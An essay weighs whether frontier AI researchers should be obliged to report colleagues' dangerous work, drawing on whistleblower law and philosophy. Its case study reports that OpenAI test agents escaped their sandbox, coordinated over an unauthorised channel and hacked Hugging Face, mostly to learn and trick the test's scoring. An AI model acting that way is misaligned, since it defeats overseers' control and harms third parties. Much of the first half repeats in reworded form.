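# Should AI researchers have a duty to report dangerous work by colleagues?

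## What would a duty to report a colleague's dangerous work require?

Under a duty to report, people must tell a designated person or body about a colleague's dangerous conduct or face a penalty. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have such duties in many places. A doctor who knows that a colleague operates while drunk, for example, may have to tell a licensing body, and may be disciplined for staying silent. Whether people who build advanced AI should have a similar duty is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the duty would require.

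Dangerous work here means research or engineering that a reasonable colleague would think creates a serious risk to people outside the project, such as a test that might let an AI system attack strangers' computers. A training run that might waste the company's money does not count. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (California law defines them by the computing power they use). A peer report is a report about the work of someone of similar standing. In principle it differs from a complaint about the employer as a whole, though the two are harder to separate at an AI company than in a hospital.

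### Permission, protection, reward and duty

Suppose an engineer learns that a teammate has switched off the monitoring on a risky test to finish sooner. She has permission to report it if no contract or rule stops her from telling someone. She has protection if the law forbids her employer to punish her for reporting. She could be rewarded if a regulator pays for such information. Even with all three, she can stay silent without blame unless she also has a duty to report.

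Public debate about AI insiders has mostly concerned whether they may speak up and how they are protected if they do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wanted the freedom to speak and did not propose requiring anyone to do so. Under Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), employees similarly "have the ability to report concerns", with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. That wording does not require an employee who notices a hazard to report it.

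Whistleblower protection legally bars retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm done to someone for reporting. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would provide such protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, commend the bill partly because companies need only refrain from retaliating to comply. The bill also does not oblige employees to report. A duty to report would still need this protection, since otherwise an employee who reported to avoid an official penalty could face retaliation. Retaliation is already a concern at AI companies. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege that the company punished them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI told NPR that they had mishandled sensitive information (*Fired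 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Finance already has rewards for whistleblowers. By mid-2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers under a programme that began in 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. People can ignore a reward without losing anything they already have, but they can lose their job for breaching a duty.

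### The six choices

Anyone drafting a duty to report must decide whom it binds. Medicine and law have registers of licensed members, so it is clear who must follow their rules. AI development has no equivalent, though *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed national organisations, modelled on medical societies, that would keep registers of developers. Without a register, the duty would have to rest on employment contracts or on a statute aimed at particular companies. The drafter would also have to say whether it covered contractors and executives as well as research staff.

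The drafter must also decide what conduct or danger triggers the duty. US law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Grassley's bill uses similar words. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a much higher threshold for the safety disclosures it protects. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds come from rules that protect people who report. Copying either into a duty without thinking would be a mistake, because a low threshold that protects more people under those rules would expose more people to punishment under a duty.

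A duty to report must also specify how sure the employee has to be. It could apply only to people who know of a danger, to those who reasonably believe there is one, or to anyone who suspects one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of safeguards for a government-led AI project, points out that experts disagree so widely about AI risks that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard is generous when used to protect employees, but it would be very demanding as a duty, because a conscientious researcher might believe that disclosing much of what goes on at work would reduce the risk.

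A report also needs a recipient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions an internal recipient (a company's board) and an external one (a designated government body). Grassley's bill covers reports inside the company and to government officials but, as Bullock and Arnold note, probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A report is confidential if the recipient knows the reporter's name but withholds it, and anonymous if the recipient never learns it. An employee who reports anonymously will struggle to show afterwards that they complied with a duty to report.

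How quickly an employee must report is a separate decision, and any deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. A thirty-day deadline could start at the first odd result or when the employee became convinced that something was wrong, which could be later.

Finally, the duty needs a penalty for failing to report, which could range from a note in a personnel file to dismissal, a fine or prosecution. The classic professional penalty is the loss of a licence, but AI researchers don't need a licence to work. A drafter can soften the penalty with a safe harbour, which protects people who report in the prescribed way. This protection matters most for employees who took part in the dangerous work themselves.

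### Why colleagues are worth asking

Much frontier AI work happens before the public sees a product, and some of it never leads to one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Companies also use such models in their own research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that these internal uses face limited outside oversight. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must disclose about the models or about how staff use them.

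Outsiders therefore depend on what a company, or someone inside it, chooses to tell them. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) supports this with evidence from elsewhere. In at least 90% of the cases it examined, the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. This is good evidence about who has the information, but it doesn't show how many employees had it and kept quiet, because such collections include only cases in which somebody spoke up.

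### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task on their own over many steps, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet, but they got out, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reports that the most common motive was to learn how the test was scored in order to trick it. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's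 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the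 road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the channel or understand what the agents' communication meant.

Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives a more general warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to messages seen by The New York Times, whose article Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

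### An employee who saw it coming

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who identified the risk beforehand and told a government body, to show how unclear her legal protection would be. The example is also a good test of a duty to report, if we suppose that she was on the team that saw the strange behaviour in late May and understood it better than her colleagues did.

Almost any version of the duty would bind her because she is on staff and works directly on the models. It would also bind her teammates, and each might assume that another had already reported the work. If she were a contractor, a rule written only for employees would not cover her.

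The trigger for the duty is harder to set. In late May the agents had broken out of their restrictions but had harmed nobody outside the company. She would have found it very difficult to point to a danger on the scale that SB 53 requires, and nothing that OpenAI or Hugging Face has described comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A duty with California's threshold would probably have left her free to stay silent about an event that OpenAI itself later called a "warning shot". The phrase "substantial and specific danger" fits better, because she could have named the models, the test and the weakness, though not the victim.

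She knew that agents had reached the internet, but she could only have predicted that they would attack someone. She would not yet have owed a report if the duty required knowledge of a danger to outsiders, though she might have if it required reasonable belief in one. But the on-call staff who looked at the June alert came to the opposite view, and a tribunal could punish them for not reporting only if it found that view unreasonable. I suspect such a tribunal would seldom convict, because reasonable people often misjudge new technology.

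## What would a duty to report a colleague's dangerous work require?

A duty to report is an obligation to tell a named recipient about a colleague's dangerous conduct, with some penalty for silence. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have such duties in many places. A doctor who knows that a colleague operates while drunk may have to inform a licensing body, and may be disciplined for staying silent. Whether people who build advanced AI should have a similar duty is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the duty would require.

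Dangerous work means research or engineering that a reasonable colleague would think creates a serious risk to people outside the project. A test that might let an AI system attack strangers' computers counts, but a training run that might waste the company's money does not. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (California law defines them by the computing power they use). A peer report is a report about the work of someone of similar standing. In principle it differs from a complaint about the employer as a whole, though the two are harder to separate at an AI company than in a hospital.

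### Permission, protection, reward and duty

Suppose an engineer learns that a teammate has switched off the monitoring on a risky test to finish sooner. She has permission to report it if no contract or rule stops her, protection if the law forbids her employer to punish her for reporting, and the prospect of a reward if a regulator pays for such information. All three leave her free to say nothing without blame, but a duty would require her to report.

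Public debate about AI insiders has mostly been about whether they may speak out and how to protect them if they do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wanted the freedom to speak, but did not propose requiring anyone to do so. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly gives employees "the ability to report concerns", with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. That wording does not require employees to report a hazard they notice.

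A duty to report would need whistleblower protection alongside it, since otherwise an employee could be officially penalized for staying silent and still suffer retaliation for reporting. Whistleblower protection legally bars retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm done to someone because they reported. One example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, which does not itself oblige employees to report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, commend the bill partly because a company need only refrain from retaliation to comply. In a current dispute over retaliation, three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege that the company punished them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information,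 according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, under a programme that began in 2012. A duty to report is stricter than an offer of a reward, because someone who breaches it can lose their job rather than just miss out on money.

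### The six choices

The drafters of a duty to report must decide whom it binds. Medicine and law have registers of licensed members, which make clear whom their rules cover. AI development has no such register, though *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed national organisations with registers of developers, on the model of medical societies. Without a register, the duty would have to rest on employment contracts or on a statute aimed at particular companies, and the drafters would have to specify whether it covered contractors and executives as well as research staff.

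The drafter also needs a trigger, meaning the conduct or danger that sets off the duty. US law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Grassley's bill uses similar words. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a much higher threshold for the safety disclosures it protects. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put it at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds come from rules about protection, and copying either into a duty without thinking would be a mistake, because a low threshold that shields more people in a protection law would expose more people to punishment in a duty.

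A duty to report must also specify whether employees have to know of a danger, reasonably believe there is one, or only suspect it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of safeguards for a government-led AI project, points out that experts disagree so widely about AI risks that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would give employees generous protection, but a duty based on it would be very demanding, because a conscientious researcher might hold that belief about much of what happens at work.

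A report also needs a recipient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board (an internal channel) and a designated government body (an external one). Grassley's bill covers reports inside the company and to government officials but, as Bullock and Arnold note, probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A report is confidential if the recipient knows the reporter's name but withholds it, and anonymous if the recipient never learns it. An employee who reports anonymously will struggle to show afterwards that they complied with a duty to report.

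How quickly an employee must report is a separate decision. A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length, because thirty days from the first odd result is a different rule from thirty days after the employee became convinced something was wrong.

Finally, the duty needs a penalty for staying silent, which could be anything from a note in a personnel file to dismissal, a fine or prosecution. The classic professional penalty is the loss of a licence, but AI researchers don't need a licence to work. A drafter can soften the penalty with a safe harbour, which protects people who report in the prescribed way. This protection matters most for employees who took part in the dangerous work themselves.

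### Why colleagues are worth asking

A large share of frontier AI work happens before the public sees a product, and some of it never leads to one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Companies also use such models in their own research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that these internal uses face limited outside oversight. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must disclose about the models or about how staff use them.

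Outsiders therefore depend on what a company, or someone inside it, chooses to tell them. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Evidence from other industries supports this. In at least 90% of the cases that *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined, the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. This is good evidence about who has the information, but not about how many employees had it and kept quiet, because every case in the collection involves someone who spoke up.

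### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, AI systems that pursue a task on their own over many steps, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet, but they got out, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do it. The most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging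 Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that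 response did not know about the channel or understand what the agents' communication meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week.

Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives a more general warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to Yang's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

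### An employee who saw it coming

Sayidali and colleagues show how unclear the legal protection would be for an OpenAI employee who had identified the risk beforehand and told a government body. This hypothetical employee is also a good test of a duty to report. Suppose she was on the team that saw the strange behaviour in late May, and understood it better than her colleagues did.

Almost any version of the duty would apply to a researcher on staff who works directly on the models. It would also apply to her teammates, and each of them might assume that someone else had already reported the dangerous work. A rule written only for employees would not cover a contractor in the same role.

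The trigger is harder to set. In late May the agents had broken out of their restrictions, but the attack on Hugging Face was still weeks away. She would have found it very hard to point to a danger on the scale SB 53 requires, and nothing OpenAI has described since comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A duty with that threshold would probably have left her free to stay silent about an event OpenAI later called a "warning shot". The phrase "substantial and specific danger" fits better, because she could have named the models, the test and the weakness, though not the victim.

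She knew that agents had reached the internet, but she could only predict that they would attack someone. She would not yet have had to report if the duty required knowledge of a danger to outsiders, but she might have if it required reasonable belief. The on-call staff who looked at the June alert took a calmer view, and a tribunal could punish them for not reporting only if it found that view unreasonable. It would probably hesitate to do so because the technology is so new.

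Who receives the report matters most in her case. An internal report might have worked, because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the May team had seen. It might equally have changed nothing, like the two employees' emails that reached executives. A report to a government body would have avoided that problem, but a duty to make one would have required her to take a legal risk with no certain protection.

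The break-in came about six weeks after the late May sighting and two weeks after the June 27 alert. A thirty-day deadline that started in late May would have produced a report before the break-in. If it had started with the June alert, it would have expired on July 27, six days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The recipient would also have needed the power to stop a test and enough time to understand the report.

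A penalty for silence would have applied to her if she had said nothing, but not to an executive who received her report and carried on. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was similar. Staff saw an alert and judged it tolerable, and executives read a warning and put the schedule first. A duty to report can get information to someone, but making that person act on it requires a further obligation on them.

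### Reckless colleagues, approved projects and other labs

A teammate who switches off monitoring to save time is the closest equivalent in AI to a surgeon who operates drunk. He is breaking his employer's rules, a colleague can see it, a manager can check it, and the company has good reason to stop it once it knows. A duty to report fits this case well, even if the only channel is internal, because whoever receives the report learns something they didn't know.

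Approved projects, such as the Hugging Face evaluation, are different because the employer already knows about the work and has decided to continue. Insiders often disagree about whether that decision is right. Some of the people who spoke to Mills thought the problems of controlling the strongest models were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. NPR reported that in July more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. If a duty covered every sincere belief that approved work is too dangerous, many of them might have to report concerns that their managers already know about and the press has already covered.

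The duty is more useful when the company is hiding something. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical developer whose internal tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The developer adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. If an employee reports this to a regulator, the regulator can check the public statement against the test results without first settling how dangerous AI is. Reporting it internally would be of little use, since the people who receive the report may be the ones who approved the statement.

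A duty to report fits work at another lab worst, because researchers seldom have first-hand evidence of it. After the July attack, AI executives had to ask OpenAI publicly for details, Fortune (2026) reported. Even METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to examine its records, had agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were. Researchers tend to hear about rival labs through friends and former colleagues, and a regulator would have to allow for both the second-hand evidence and the reporter's commercial motive. Outsiders do sometimes get direct evidence and report it without a duty to do so. Independent security researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and they told the company, which at first disregarded them, according to Business Standard.

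## Do researchers have a moral obligation to report?

A researcher who learns of a colleague's dangerous work might be morally wrong to stay silent, even if no law or contract penalises silence. Philosophers have argued for decades about when silence is wrong, but they have mostly written about whistleblowing, in which an employee takes information about wrongdoing outside the usual chain of command, often to the public. Telling the company's safety team about a teammate is a milder step, and some of the arguments lead to different conclusions about it.

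### De George's conditions

The American business ethicist Richard De George proposed the standard test, with engineers at large companies in mind. In the passage that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he permits an employee to go public about an unsafe product when three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors about the danger.
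3. If the immediate superiors gave no satisfaction, the employee has tried every other channel in the company, including the board of directors.

An employee who meets these conditions may go public, but does nothing wrong by staying silent. Going public becomes obligatory only if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial outsider that the company is wrong.
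5. There is strong evidence that publicity will actually prevent the harm.

De George was trying to settle a conflict between loyalty to the firm and the duty to prevent harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he thinks a serious enough harm can outweigh loyalty. Trying internal channels first limits the damage to the firm, since publicity is unnecessary if a manager fixes the problem. Requiring that a report be likely to succeed spares employees a sacrifice that would achieve nothing.

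Commentators disagree about whether De George also takes the employee's own losses into account. The encyclopedia reports that he does, but Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, complains that he doesn't. The five conditions support Bouville, because none of them mentions these losses. But De George would have had little reason to ask for strong evidence of success if he thought that employees would lose nothing by speaking up.

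### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, thought this standard theory did not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three problems with it as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The theory usually starts from a duty to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer greatly. Some expose wrongs that harm nobody in the ordinary sense, and many speak too late to prevent anything.

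The test case in Davis's *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified before the presidential commission on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. His testimony came too late to save the crew. It could help keep the official record accurate, but Davis thought that calling a false record a "harm" stretched the word to mean little more than "wrong".

Davis proposed that the obligation comes from complicity in wrongdoing "rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*. On his account, an employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Her purpose is to stop taking part, so she can be obliged to speak out even if the firm carries on. This account also makes it easier to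 justify expecting a large sacrifice from her, because we generally expect people to give up more to avoid doing wrong themselves than to help a stranger.

Kline replies that the paradoxes rest on misreadings, both of the standard theory and of cases like Challenger. He also argues that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when disclosures ruin a company's reputation and its workers lose their jobs. This objection is strong because, if whistleblowing were mainly a way to avoid complicity, outsiders would have little reason to care whether anyone did it.

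Complicity is also an awkward basis for a duty to report colleagues, because someone who understands a danger may not have contributed to it. Davis's rule could oblige an engineer to speak up about a colleague's reckless experiment because she built the software for it. The same rule could allow a researcher who only read about the experiment in a shared channel to say nothing, even if he understood the danger better.

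According to *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, a paper in the journal Philosophical Studies, people have obligations concerning how others deliberate about right and wrong. On this view, someone who breaches such an obligation by staying silent becomes complicit, even if the silence neither causes the wrong nor aims to support it. One example is an academic who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and does not report it. Another is a company director who knows of serious wrongdoing and does not tell the board, the regulators or the press.

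Most readers will agree about the academic and the director. But on this view, silence is complicity only when the person already had an obligation to speak, and the paper leaves largely open what those obligations are. The director clearly has one because of his position, but the dispute is about whether a fellow researcher has one too.

### Reporting as part of the job

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola accept that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may deserve praise without being a duty. They argue that it becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. As members of the institution, people then owe it to one another and to the public to reveal its failures.

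De George treats disclosure as an emergency measure that needs a special justification. Bocchiola and Ceva's *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* (2021) instead defends it as an ordinary practice. The book places disclosure within an "ethics of office", which makes people who hold positions in an institution responsible for examining and correcting how it works. On this view, a researcher at an AI company who noticed that a teammate had switched off a monitor would tell the safety lead much as she would point out a bug, without first needing to prove that disaster was coming.

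*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a critical reply to a related account by Ceva and Ferretti, argues that whistleblowing should remain a last resort. It also objects that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract wrongdoing, and so in their responsibility for it. The head of an evaluations team can stop a test, while a contractor who labels data may not know whom to ask. An obligation that comes with a job should therefore be heavier for the head of the team.

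It is less clear that AI researchers hold an "office". Ceva and Bocchiola draw on cases such as those of Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who disclosed US government secrets, and Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, writes about civil servants. AI researchers mostly work for private companies, and the public has not entrusted them with any powers, though it does depend on their knowledge. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (2020) points out that the agencies that deploy AI systems are generally unqualified to assess them, and concludes that those who have the information must be honest and forthcoming with it. This supports being candid about one's own system more directly than reporting on a colleague's. A company could considerably strengthen the obligation to report colleagues by making such reports part of the job. The obligation would then be strongest for the staff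 it hires to watch for danger.

### Rescue when the price is a career

In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child by wading in and getting muddy. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must do so. The principle is that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* gives this principle as the basis of the standard theory of whistleblowing. It applies to a researcher who sees a colleague running a dangerous experiment, whatever her job title and whether or not she contributed to the work. If one message to the safety team could prevent an attack on strangers' computers, she ought to send it.

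The argument for a duty to report weakens as reporting requires more personal sacrifice. Tyler Shultz told a regulator that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving people about its products, and his family ran up hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on business ethics appeals to a general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for others, even to protect important interests. When employers and legislators protect whistleblowers, they reduce the sacrifice, so a researcher can have a duty to make a report that would otherwise have been merely admirable.

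Uncertainty weakens the argument as well. Suppose a researcher thinks an experiment has a one in ten chance of causing serious harm, and that her report would have a one in five chance of preventing that harm. By her estimate, reporting has a 2% chance of preventing serious harm. That is easily enough to oblige her to report if doing so would only lead to an awkward conversation. But if reporting would end her career, on average fifty people in her position would have to lose their careers to prevent one incident, and it becomes hard to say that each of them was obliged to report.

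The obligation to report soon becomes limitless if the possibility of thousands of deaths can justify the loss of fifty careers, because a researcher can imagine some small chance of catastrophe in almost any experiment on a powerful model. These chances are guesses, and whether a researcher should report can depend on whether the guess is one in a thousand or one in a million. The rescue argument is most convincing when reporting requires little sacrifice and the harm is fairly likely.

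Bouville thinks the duty to save lives by reporting fails altogether when it requires great personal sacrifice. He writes that anyone could sell their house and belongings, send the money to starving people, and save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet practically nobody does. If we claim that people who can save lives must make such sacrifices, we set a rule for others that we don't follow ourselves. This may only show that most of us give too little. Bouville also overlooks a difference between the cases, since millions of people could send the money, while the researcher may be one of three or four who know about the experiment. Still, his argument is a fair warning to anyone who would demand a sacrifice from an engineer that they have never made themselves.

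### Loyalty, suspicion and honest disagreement

Loyalty is the oldest objection to reporting. In *Loyalty*, Kleinig describes it as perseverance in an association to which a person has become committed as part of their identity. Employers expect staff to deal with grievances inside the organisation. Kleinig's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that when someone goes outside it, the investigation can hurt many people there who did nothing wrong.

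Some philosophers deny that employees owe this loyalty. Ronald Duska sees employment as an exchange of money for labour, which is too limited a relationship to create a duty of loyalty. *Dissolving the Moral Dilemma of Whistleblowing* argues that a requirement of loyalty strong enough to create a dilemma is inconsistent with John Rawls's political philosophy. Kleinig takes loyalty more seriously, but holds that a loyal member can criticise an organisation to correct it and that an organisation can forfeit loyalty by its conduct. Loyalty to the employer is hardly an objection to reporting inside the company, because the company usually needs to know that an employee is running a dangerous experiment.

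Loyalty to the colleague is harder to dismiss, since he may be a friend and may lose his job. Kleinig gives the example of a person who lets down a friend to attend to his own dying mother, and who is not disloyal for putting her needs first. A researcher can likewise put strangers' safety before a friend's interests, though she may owe him an explanation. This argument is weaker when the danger is doubtful, because she is then exposing her friend to a definite harm to prevent one that may never happen.

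Reporting can also damage collaboration. Researchers share half-finished results, failed runs and embarrassing logs, and they may stop if any of these could lead to an accusation. Hazards would then be harder to spot, and false alarms would make the distrust worse. Bocchiola and Ceva's approach contains a partial answer, because a report seems less like a denunciation when reporting is routine. That is plausible if reports usually lead to the experiment being fixed, but much less so if they usually lead to the colleague being disciplined.

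Bouville's sharpest argument is that people who want to encourage whistleblowing contradict themselves when they call it a moral obligation and call whistleblowers heroes, since a hero does more than duty requires. He is equally scornful of textbooks that call whistleblowing obligatory but let an employee invoke a "duty" to her family whenever the sacrifice is too great. He considers this bad faith because it disguises a personal choice as an obligation.

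The contradiction disappears if the obligation and the heroism belong to different acts. A researcher can be obliged to tell the safety team about a hazard, and heroic if she sacrifices her career to tell a newspaper. The bad faith that Bouville describes comes from pretending that the harm to oneself does not matter and then finding a nobler excuse for not reporting. Saying openly from the start that the obligation ends where that harm becomes severe is not bad faith.

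Honest disagreement about danger is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields. Two competent researchers can read the same log and reach opposite conclusions. If researchers had to report whatever they believed to be dangerous, the duty would fall mainly on the more anxious ones, and their colleagues could be investigated over a difference of opinion. Kleinig argues that a whistleblower's reasons should be strong enough to defend in public. For reports inside a company, a less demanding solution is to oblige researchers to report facts. Both researchers can agree that an agent reached the internet when it should not have, and the recipient of the report can decide how dangerous that was. But this does not help when researchers agree on the facts and dispute whether an approved project should exist.

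### A researcher with two log entries

Consider a researcher at a frontier developer whose colleague is training an agent to find security flaws. In a shared log she sees that the agent has twice contacted a computer outside the company. She can't open her colleague's configuration files, so she doesn't know whether the computer's owner agreed to take part. The training run will end in nine days.

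De George requires that serious harm will occur, and she can say only that it may. The agent could be attacking a stranger, or it could be practising on a machine that the company rents. On a strict reading, she does not even have permission to go public. De George also requires her to tell her superiors, which she can do this afternoon, and to work through every channel up to the board, which would be hard to do within nine days. His list contains no exception for urgent cases.

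Her evidence is also too thin to persuade an impartial outsider, who would want to see the configuration files before taking her side. The company's policy may not even be at fault, since her colleague may be breaking it. Finally, she has no strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm. A news story might push the company to stop the run, but it might equally appear after the run had ended, or reveal the weakness to other attackers.

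She therefore has no obligation to go public, and probably no permission either. But most of these failures would not matter if she told her manager, who can open the files, pause the run and ask the colleague what the computer is. The manager can do this without proof that harm is coming, and an innocent explanation would take only a few minutes to hear. De George treats telling one's superiors as a preliminary step and sets no standard of evidence for it. Because telling her manager takes little effort and the possible harm is serious, the rescue argument gives her a good reason to do it. Davis's theory helps her less, because two log entries are not enough to show serious wrongdoing, and her own work may have nothing to do with the run.

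If the manager dismisses her concern, the researcher's position becomes much harder, because the next step is riskier for her and her evidence is no stronger. A regulator with the power to inspect the files could finish the inquiry that she cannot, so partial evidence might be enough to justify reporting to one. Whether she is obliged to do so depends largely on how well the law would protect her.

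### From a moral obligation to a penalty

Even if the researcher should have told her manager, it doesn't follow that anyone should punish her for not doing so. Breaking a promise to a friend is usually wrong, but few people want courts to fine those who do it. Kleinig similarly argues that even when whistleblowing is morally obligatory, there may be reasons not to require it by law, and that even when the law does require it, the burden on the whistleblower may excuse silence.

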